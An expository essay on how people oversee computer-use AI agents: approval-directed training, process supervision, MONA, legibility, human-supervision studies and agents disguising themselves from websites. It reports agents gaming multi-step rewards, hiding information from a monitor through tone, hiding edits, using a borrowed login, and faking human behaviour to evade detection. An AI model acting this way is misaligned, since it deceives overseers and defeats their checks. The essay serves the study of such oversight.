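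$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s_t, a)\right]$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the overseer's rating of action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody can rate every action as it happens, so the agent has to learn to predict the missing ratings from a sample.

Approval differs from imitation because the overseer only has to recognise a good step, not perform it. An overseer who knows the "fill_blank_down" tool can give it the top rating even though no employee ever called it. Approval also differs from outcome reward because the overseer rates each step before seeing its consequences. If reading a colleague's notes makes success more likely, outcome reward reinforces the habit. Approval rewards it only if the overseer would have thought it a good idea beforehand.

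Suppose the overseer for B1:E30 is an employee who knows spreadsheets well and can read Python. She would approve of clicking and typing, though with dozens of gaps she might rate the formula trick higher, because retyping can introduce mistakes. She would approve of a ten-line script if the company lets the agent run code and the agent saves a copy of the file first. One of the program's developers could tell whether the undocumented command is safe, but she may have to reject it or ask for a test on a copy. She would reject the borrowed login when the agent tried to use the password, even though the cells would end up right. The agent's restraint is limited by its overseer's, so an overseer who shares passwords herself might allow the login.

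The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano illustrates this with a bridge that may collapse. In the spreadsheet case, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the undocumented command corrupts the file, and believes the overseer knows whether it does. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, running the command at once has an expected rating of 0.99 and making a copy first has 0.01, so the agent takes the risk. If she instead rates making a copy 0.999 in either case, because it takes only a few seconds, the agent makes the copy.

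Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently than agents with a badly specified goal. An overseer who rates carelessly gets a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. But an approval-directed agent's decisions can be no better than the less capable of the two, agent or overseer, can recognise.

The timing of the overseer's judgement also matters. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 blog post, discusses a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the rating a person will give later can gain by deceiving that person. If the agent instead chooses between plans using the person's present judgement, a plan to deceive scores badly because the person doesn't want to be deceived. An agent that fills in a copy and presents it as the original might satisfy a manager who inspects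 the result, but the manager would reject that plan if the agent described it first.

### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for a broader version of the idea. They contrasted systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly with systems trained end to end on final results. Supervising the process can include demonstrating each step as well as rating it, so it overlaps with imitation.

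People often trust a process before seeing its results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. For an AI that advises a business, outcome-based training uses decisions that look good in hindsight. Process-based training uses decisions that look good to a supervisor before the results are known, and gives the supervisor AI tools for examining them.

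Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer foresight. Some results come too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over decades, and an AI system can learn to game any measure of results. They concede that training all the parts together on one measure will almost always raise that measure, but the separate parts then stop having a clear meaning. Image recognition and language processing had already moved to this kind of training. Developers of computer-use agents have largely done the same, and the final training stages of both UI-Mate and Qwen-UI-Agent reward the end state.

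### Early evidence from mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison on a task in ordinary language. Their DeepMind models solved grade-school word problems in written steps. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was right, and others from worked solutions or from people's labels on individual steps. People then checked the steps in solutions that had reached the right answer:

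| Feedback in training | How the model chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

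The two kinds of feedback produced similar numbers of right answers, but far fewer of those answers relied on bad reasoning when the feedback was on the process. The last column is noisy because raters disagreed about what counted as a major mistake.

Reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's labels for steps than with the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this depends on the subject. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also indirectly rewards sound steps. In other subjects a bad step can help an agent earn reward, as when it manipulates users into reporting satisfaction or uses the borrowed password.

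In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and at a much larger scale. People marked steps in GPT-4's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025). OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that the reward model trained on steps was "much more reliable" than the one trained on outcomes, but that it was not known how far this would hold outside mathematics.

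Later results were more mixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step-level reward models usually fail to generalise to harder problems, and do worse than language models asked to critique each step. Researchers also looked for cheaper labels. Math-Shepherd, as described in *LeanPRM* (2026), scores a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from a program that checks formal proofs.

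Office work has no proof checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's single action is correct, so developers estimate this from eventual outcomes. The score for each step then depends on the result again. If logging in as a colleague leads to a finished spreadsheet nine times in ten, that step gets a high score.

Rewarding steps is therefore not the same as approving them. One common technique, potential-based shaping, gives the agent a bonus for moving to a more promising state. If $\Phi(s)$ measures how promising a state is, the bonus at each step is $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and over a whole attempt the bonuses add up to

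$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so if the developer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end, every route from the same starting screen earns the same total bonus. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) recommends shaping because it supplies feedback along the way without changing which actions are best for the outcome. But a developer who wants to exclude the borrowed password needs ratings that can change which route is best.

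### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned approval into a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. It chooses the action that maximises

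$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

MONA drops the sum over later rewards and adds the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the value of each step in advance.

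The spreadsheet agent might first write the test for its own work and then fill the cells. Say the overseer gives a thorough test 0.9 and a lax one, which only looks for blanks, 0.8. Filling the cells then earns 0.6 under the thorough test and 1.0 under the lax one. In ordinary training without a discount, the agent learns to write the lax test because its total reward is higher (1.8 against 1.5). Under MONA, the agent learns to write the thorough test because only the overseer's score for the test counts at that step. This works even though the overseer never noticed that the lax test could be exploited.

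Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. They rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then passed them with programs that failed better tests the researchers had held back. Although both models received the same ratings, the MONA model scored lower on the training reward and higher on the held-back tests.

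In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to income, and warned that an English applicant had very little disposable income. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality. The monitor probably did not cause the ordinarily trained model to hide the information, because that model behaved the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

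The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the difference between ordinary training and MONA from the published data for a neural network version. The ordinarily trained agent cheated this way in 91.5% of attempts. With MONA and ideal approval, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

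The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result, the agent again conveyed nationality through tone. They conclude that approval must not use the observed consequences of an action, which rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's. Approval is safest when the overseer predicts whether a step would help her finish the task herself. Predicting whether it would help the agent finish is less restrictive, and they think this will often be the right choice. An overseer who waits for the real result and rates the step by it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

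Heath also replaced the ideal approval with a model trained to predict it. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, but it suggests that the approval model is the difficult part to build.

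MONA does not prevent a bad action if that action alone earns a high rating. The programming model could still write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, and an office agent could use a colleague's password if the overseer failed to object. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned that an agent trained against a monitor by ordinary reinforcement learning may learn to evade it. Since then, Anthropic has reported agents that hid edits and disguised requests for permissions, which strengthens the case for trying MONA on office agents.

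### Phone agents that stop when the screen doesn't support the next step

A less demanding standard than full approval is that each step should make sense given the agent's information and stated reasoning. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent to choose actions that are supported by the instruction and the current screen, and that match the reasoning it has just written. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent should go back or stop.

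They started from recorded phone tasks and made "trap" steps by covering part of the screen, altering its content or changing the instruction, so that the recorded action no longer made sense. The agent first learned from examples of correct behaviour, including on traps. It then trained by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$r = 0.85\,R_{\text{match}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term measures how closely the action matches a reference action. The second uses keyword rules to check, for example, that an agent did not click after writing "type".

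In this training, eight attempts at the same step often all succeed or all fail, and then GRPO provides no training signal. Hu and colleagues add two imaginary attempts to each group, one scoring 0 and one scoring 1. If all eight real attempts score 1, the average becomes 0.9, so each real attempt is still slightly better than average and training continues to reinforce it.

| Measure | Original model | After examples | After reward training |
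|---|---|---|---|
| Trap steps handled correctly | 13.9% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary steps correct | 60.4% | 60.6% | 65.6% |
| Carried on when it should have stopped | 57.8% | 17.9% | 8.9% |
| Stopped when it should have carried on | 5.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Action contradicted its reasoning | 59.3% | 27.6% | 17.2% |

Most of the improvement on traps came from the examples of traps in the training data. An agent trained without any handled only 16.8% of traps, so it did not learn when to stop from recordings of ordinary work. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only consistency, the agent got just 5.7% of ordinary steps right. An agent trained on one collection of phone tasks and tested on another handled 76.7% of traps, up from 7.5%, but its score on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 35.1%.

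The work concerns individual steps, but its use of reference actions makes it closer to imitation than to approval. The agent could only tap, swipe, type, press system buttons and stop, so the experiment does not show how it would treat a hidden command. An agent could also meet both requirements without showing restraint. If it sees a colleague's password on the screen, writes that it will log in as the colleague and then does so, it has acted on the evidence and kept to its stated reasoning. Its statement gives an overseer something clear to reject, but that help is limited because, as Uesato and colleagues caution, written reasoning need not reflect what happens inside the network.

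### What overseers get wrong

An overseer can reject a good step because it is unfamiliar. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned it. In office work the loss is often small, because an agent whose command for filling blanks is rejected can still use a slower method that works. The loss is larger when people understand the task poorly. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where a developer can measure power use and area but needs detailed expertise to judge each placement.

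The opposite mistake is to approve a harmful step because it looks ordinary. An overseer who sees only the latest screenshot may approve saving the file without knowing that the agent logged in as someone else ten steps earlier. She may also approve pasting the formula results because the numbers look right, and miss that the agent skipped the conversion to plain values. *Agentic In-Context Learning* describes the same weakness in scores that depend only on the latest record.

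Approving each step also takes a lot of reading. On the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 597 tool calls. An overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 1.7 hours, slightly longer than a skilled person typically takes to do the task. GPT-5.5 made far fewer calls, but one call can contain a script that takes much longer than ten seconds to understand. If overseers rate a sample of steps during training, they don't have to review every step in daily use, but the agent then relies on a model of the overseer, which may be wrong about the steps that nobody rated.

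### Helping the overseer

Step size is part of the answer, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. An agent could submit a long script in sections that copy the file, find the blanks and fill them, each with a short explanation. Under MONA, training would not reward the agent for planting something in the first section to exploit in the third. The overseer could also run the script on a copy and inspect the changed cells. This is sensible when the agent is in use, but if those inspections become training ratings, approval again depends on outcomes.

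AI systems can also help with the judging. Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer and the agent together, so that at each stage the AI-assisted overseer needs to be only slightly more capable than the agent. In mathematics, *ScalePRM* (2025) has one model verify each step of a solution, another criticise the verification and a third merge the two into a corrected verification for use as training data. An assistant for the spreadsheet overseer could explain each line of a script and look up what an undocumented command does.

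But the assistant has to answer the right question. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who relies on a prediction market to estimate how useful a step will be. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the nationality hidden in the tone and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it. An assistant would mislead her in the same way if it reported only whether the borrowed password would get the spreadsheet finished.

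Researchers disagree about whether an overseer, even with assistance, can keep up with much more capable agents. The 2026 blog post on approval-directed agents rejects Christiano's methods for strengthening the overseer, arguing that she cannot rate a plan built on concepts she has never heard of. The post still suggests that the basic idea may be sound, because people sometimes behave this way. For example, someone proud of being honest usually won't trick their hero into admiring their honesty, even if the trick would work. The post offers no method for building this behaviour into an AI system.

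Some approvals need no judgement, so a program can give them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues for such fixed checks because an agent can learn to game a trained judge. In the spreadsheet example, a program could block any edit to a file that the current account has no permission to change. That would not stop the agent from using the colleague's borrowed login, because the colleague is allowed to edit the file. The program would also have to check that the account belongs to the person who gave the agent the task.

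## Whether human-like behaviour makes an agent easier to follow and trust

A supervisor can object to something an agent does, such as using a borrowed login, only if she notices it. Following an agent involves seeing what it does, predicting what it will do next, and knowing why. An agent that works as people do may seem easier to supervise because she already knows what filling a column looks like, but she can see an action without being able to predict the next one or understand its purpose. Suppose she watches the agent select some empty columns beside B1:E30. If she has never heard of the formula trick, she can't predict the next step and may think the agent picked the wrong columns. With a script she wrote last year, she knows what will happen and why, although nothing moves on the screen while it runs.

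### The expected path and the revealing path

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable robot motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. For example, when a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together, people expect it to move straight towards the bottle, but for much of the way a straight reach could end at either one. If the arm swings out to the right, the movement looks odd but soon rules out the left-hand bottle.

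The mathematics assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Let $C(\tau)$ be the cost of a trajectory $\tau$, such as its length. The most predictable way to reach goal $G$ is then the cheapest one. For legibility, suppose the observer has seen the movement from the start $S$ to the present point $Q$, and let $V_G(x)$ be the lowest cost of getting from $x$ to $G$. Counting only the cheapest way of continuing, the probability she gives to each goal is

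$$P(G \mid \tau_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\, \exp\!\big(-\left[\,C(\tau_{S \to Q}) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,\right]\big)$$

The square brackets contain the detour, the extra cost of going to $G$ by way of $Q$. The observer therefore favours the goal for which the movement so far is the smallest detour.

The same reasoning works for a spreadsheet. Suppose the supervisor thinks the agent will either fill the blanks or delete the rows that contain them, with equal probability, and each step costs 1. Selecting the range is an efficient first step towards both goals, so it tells her nothing. Now the agent types the heading "filled values" above an empty column. If it intends to fill the blanks, it has wasted one step. If it intends to delete rows, it has wasted three, because it must also select the heading and clear it. The probability that it will fill the blanks rises to

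$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.88$$

An employee in a hurry would leave the heading out, so typing it makes the agent slightly less human-like and much easier to understand.

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction between predictable and legible paths on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it, from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reports that the predictable path matched expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. The legible path scored 6.75 on a measure combining speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable path and about 2.5 for random guessing. Each effect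 was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation.

HERB was an exception, because people found its direct reach no more predictable than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. People's expectations therefore depend on what they believe the robot's body can do. Similarly, a supervisor who knows that an agent can run code may not expect it to click through menus.

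In a second experiment, exaggerating the dot's swing helped people recognise its goal sooner, but going beyond a moderate swing didn't help further. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were less confident after the widest swing than after a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target.

### The price of doing what people expect

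Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University applied a similar idea to whole plans. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, have the agent choose the plan $p$ that achieves the goal and minimises

$$c(p) + \delta(p, p_H)$$

Here $c(p)$ is the plan's cost, $p_H$ is the plan the observer expects, and $\delta$ is the distance between the two plans. The expected plan is the one that would be best if the observer's beliefs about the agent were true. The real agent may be unable to carry it out, so it serves only as a guide. A later book from the group, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), allows for several expected plans and measures the distance to the nearest one.

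One of the distances that Kulkarni and colleagues use is the share of actions that the two plans do not have in common. If $A$ and $B$ are their sets of actions, it is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the supervisor expects the agent to select the cells, copy them, use Paste Special and save. If the agent instead opens a terminal, runs a script and saves, its actions and the expected ones include six different actions, of which they share one, so the distance is 0.83. If the agent opens a note containing a colleague's password, logs in with it, and then does all four expected steps, the distance is 0.33. By this measure, the agent that used a colleague's password is much closer to what she expects than the one that ran a harmless script.

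Kulkarni and colleagues also ask people to label each action as explicable or not, then train a model to predict these labels from the distances. A supervisor who saw the login would probably label it inexplicable. But a plan's score is the share of its actions that people find explicable, so one login among 50 ordinary steps lowers the score by only about two percentage points. A plan can therefore score well even if it contains a serious breach.

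In tests with a simulated car, ten people rated the explicable plan above the most efficient one in all 13 problems, and in seven of these it was less efficient. Some improvements didn't reduce efficiency, such as switching on the indicator before changing lanes instead of afterwards. Others reduced it considerably. A delivery robot could save time by carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but people preferred it to make separate trips, which were also safer because the drink might spill.

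An agent can instead explain an unexpected plan, which corrects the supervisor's beliefs but takes up her attention. Kulkarni and colleagues also note that an agent that matches expectations could deceive people by confirming false beliefs. For example, an office agent could click through the menus for show after a script had already done the work.

### Watching clicks and reading logs

Zhang and colleagues argue that screen actions let users see each step as it happens, so users can step in or change course, which is harder when API calls run in the background. The researchers also expect people to trust an agent more if it follows the steps a person would take, but they present no data from users on either point.

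Human-like behaviour can make an agent easier to follow only if somebody is watching, which is unlikely when a long task takes hundreds of tool calls. A company can permit API calls one by one, and the calls leave exact logs that a program can later search for any call that touched a second file. A recording of clicks is harder to search because someone first has to work out what was under the cursor at each click.

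A log has limits too. It records a script as a single command unless the system also records what the script changed, and it doesn't include the agent's reasons. A log written by the agent itself can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising web agents that shows a written account of each step. One participant read in this account that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser had added only two. Checking the shopping cart would have revealed the mistake.

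Screen actions are most useful to a supervisor who is present and can interrupt, while a log kept by the service is better for checking afterwards. An agent that works through an API could also show each change in an open spreadsheet, so that the supervisor could follow its work without the agent having to click.

### What supervisors miss

In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites with dark patterns, designs that steer users towards choices against their interests. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, on eight others by watching recordings. They could pause a recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play on, or reject them by skipping the rest.

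Supervised runs avoided the trap more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The avoidance rate rose from 33.3% to 80.0% for boxes ticked in advance, but fell from 40.0% to 25.0% for sites that forced users to register. Each comparison had only about 11 people, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the overall pattern favours supervision.

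The supervisors could see what the agent did but often didn't know why. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess its reasons, for instance by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, often missing fast actions. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone.

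Part of the improvement came from supervisors stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. If developers trained an agent to scroll through the terms at reading speed, supervisors would lose this warning sign, even if the agent ignored the text.

Supervisors who could take control did not reliably catch mistakes either. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. In the runs that did not time out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together gave wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In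 six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

### Familiar steps and misplaced confidence

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to judge finished tasks using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken. A cited answer linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

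| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Answer with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants were worst at catching wrong answers with the summary that focused most on the agent's process. Six participants explained at least one mistaken verdict by saying that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another said that a path unlike their own was a reason to double-check. The comparison between summaries is rough because each kind was shown with different tasks.

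The third study tested an interface that combined the list of requirements with easier access to the agent's steps. Its twelve participants found errors faster than with the original interface, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one using the original interface.

These studies support the worry that human-like behaviour leads people to trust an agent more than its reliability justifies, but they don't measure the effect directly. To do that, researchers would have to show people equally reliable agents that differ in how human-like their routes are. The studies also had few participants, most of whom already knew about agents.

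There is a separate reason to expect the problem in agents trained on demonstrations. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its steps look reasonable in 95% of its correct runs and 80% of its wrong ones. After seeing reasonable steps, a supervisor should believe that the answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.73$$

Seeing an agent take familiar steps should hardly change a user's confidence that it completed the task. Familiar steps are good evidence of success only if failed runs look different, and training an agent to copy people makes its failed runs look familiar too.

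An agent can also take familiar steps for reasons people would not share. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-4o avoided a product promoted with emotional language, as a sceptical shopper might. But its written reasoning contained nothing about the language, only that it was choosing the first item with a reasonable price. On another site, which slipped an extra item into the cart, Claude 3.7 noted the duplicate but went on to the checkout, whereas seventy per cent of people noticed the extra item and removed it.

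Until the checkout, Claude's clicks could have passed for an ordinary shopper's. A supervisor who assumed it also had a shopper's reasons would have expected it to remove the item. These models are old, and newer ones may well handle the same cart correctly. But a supervisor could still make the same mistake with any agent that learned people's actions without learning what they were responding to, like the driving model trained by imitation that braked when a dashboard light came on.

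### Trust in an agent depends on the task

People also care whether they authorised an action, however familiar it looks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an openly available agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. They used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which file to hand in for an assignment. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

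The students' trust dropped most for the email, with an average trust rating of 3.10 and a rating of 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask first. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the students didn't react the same way, probably because they could inspect the result before anything left their computer. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. Only the email was clearly both, so the study can't show how much each matters.

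The students regretted handing over a task when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". Having the agent click the send button as a person does would not remove the cause, because the student still would not have seen the email first. Similarly, an employee might happily let a script fill B1:E30 in a copy of the file but want to approve the final save to a shared folder.

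*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends controls that address these needs more directly than human-like behaviour does. A preview of the plan helps the user predict what the agent will do. An explanation gives the agent's stated reason for an action, but it is useful only if it reflects what led to the action. The agent asks for confirmation before a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope, and the user can pause it or take over. Each control works with both screen actions and API calls.

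### How well websites can tell agents from people

Human-like behaviour can hide an agent from people who did not set it to work, such as a website's owner or a colleague who receives its email. Many websites have a commercial reason to look for agents, because they earn money from advertisements that agents skip. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the Doubao phone assistant, whose attempts to work across several apps led WeChat and other platforms to restrict users' accounts.

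Zhu and colleagues recorded people and five agent systems using 21 phone apps. The agents were easy to tell apart from people by their behaviour alone. They swiped in almost straight lines and their taps lasted almost no time, whereas people's swipes curved and their taps lasted between 0.05 and 0.10 seconds. One agent typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and another for 50 to 80. Two trained classifiers distinguished unmodified agents from people with 98% to 100% accuracy.

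They then tried to make the agents' touches and timing look human. This fooled some simple rules, but the stronger classifier's accuracy never fell below 94.5%. When the agents used the full set of changes in live tasks, the results were:

| Kind of app | Success, unmodified | Success, modified | Accuracy of the stronger classifier, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 48% | 45% | 99.9% |
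| Shopping | 81% | 60% | 99.9% |
| Video streaming | 61% | 75% | 99.7% |
| Trip planning | 75% | 15% | 99.9% |
| Office and learning | 58% | 29% | 99.9% |

These results contradict Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that agents can become much more human-like "without sacrificing performance". Success fell in four of the five groups, and the classifier still recognised the agents almost every time. Lighter changes reduced success less and sometimes coincided with higher success, which suggests that the individual success rates are noisy. The fall in trip planning is too large to dismiss as noise. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a change in the agent's timing that also disturbed the app while the agent was working.

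Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents when most visitors are people. Suppose a website has 10,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents, and its detector correctly classifies 98% of each group. It flags 98 agents and 198 people, so about two out of three flagged visitors are human. At 94.5% accuracy, about six out of seven flagged visitors are human. A website that blocks every visitor it flags would shut out many customers, and as agents move more like people, it will have to either let more agents through or block more people.

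### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to block one such agent, an assistant that can shop for users in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

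On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

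How Comet works was central to the decision. It runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's systems. An agent that contacted a shop from its developer's own servers would raise a different question.

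Perplexity likened its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does far more than display pages, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons, so its decision did not depend on how human the assistant's behaviour looked.

The judges also thought the ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

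The August ruling did not end the dispute, because it sent the case back to the lower court. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. A user's permission may therefore be enough to avoid this kind of hacking claim but not to satisfy the shop.

### Agents that identify themselves

If agents identified themselves, websites would not have to guess from swipes and pauses whether a visitor is a person. The simplest method is the line of text that every browser sends to identify itself, but any program can send a false one. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company behind an agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. An internet standard from 2024, HTTP Message Signatures, specifies how to do this, and in 2025 OpenAI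 began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent.

A valid signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not that the user approved the purchase or that the agent will behave well. A visitor without a signature may still be an agent. Signing is also harder for an agent like Comet's, which sends requests from the user's computer, because someone could copy a secret key stored there and use it in another program.

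Developers also need a reason to sign their agents. A website can more easily block an agent that identifies itself than one that doesn't, so honest agents may end up with less access. Websites could encourage signing by giving signed agents benefits such as a documented API or permission to make a limited number of purchases.

The simplest way to identify an agent inside a company is to give it its own account. If the agent works in an employee's account, a spreadsheet's history shows the employee's name beside every change, and colleagues can't tell whether the employee or the agent made it. With a separate account, the agent's name appears beside its changes. The agent can also state in its emails that an assistant sent them and name the person it was working for.

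## How to decide what counts as correct

Giving the agent its own account makes it clear who changed B1:E30, but somebody still has to judge whether the change was correct. A company could compare the finished file with a correct copy. It could compare the agent's steps with a recording of an employee. Or it could check the file and also check that the agent kept to a list of rules. Suppose the recording shows the formula trick, and the rules are to work only in one's own account and to use only approved tools, which include Python:

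| Way of filling the blanks | File only | Recorded steps | File and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking and typing | Pass | Pass with the formula trick, fail with retyping | Pass |
| Python script | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Undocumented command | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Someone else's login | Pass | Matches except for the login | Fail |

Which column is right depends on what the company wants the agent for. Each method also produces its own errors, and researchers have begun to count them.

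### Checking only the result

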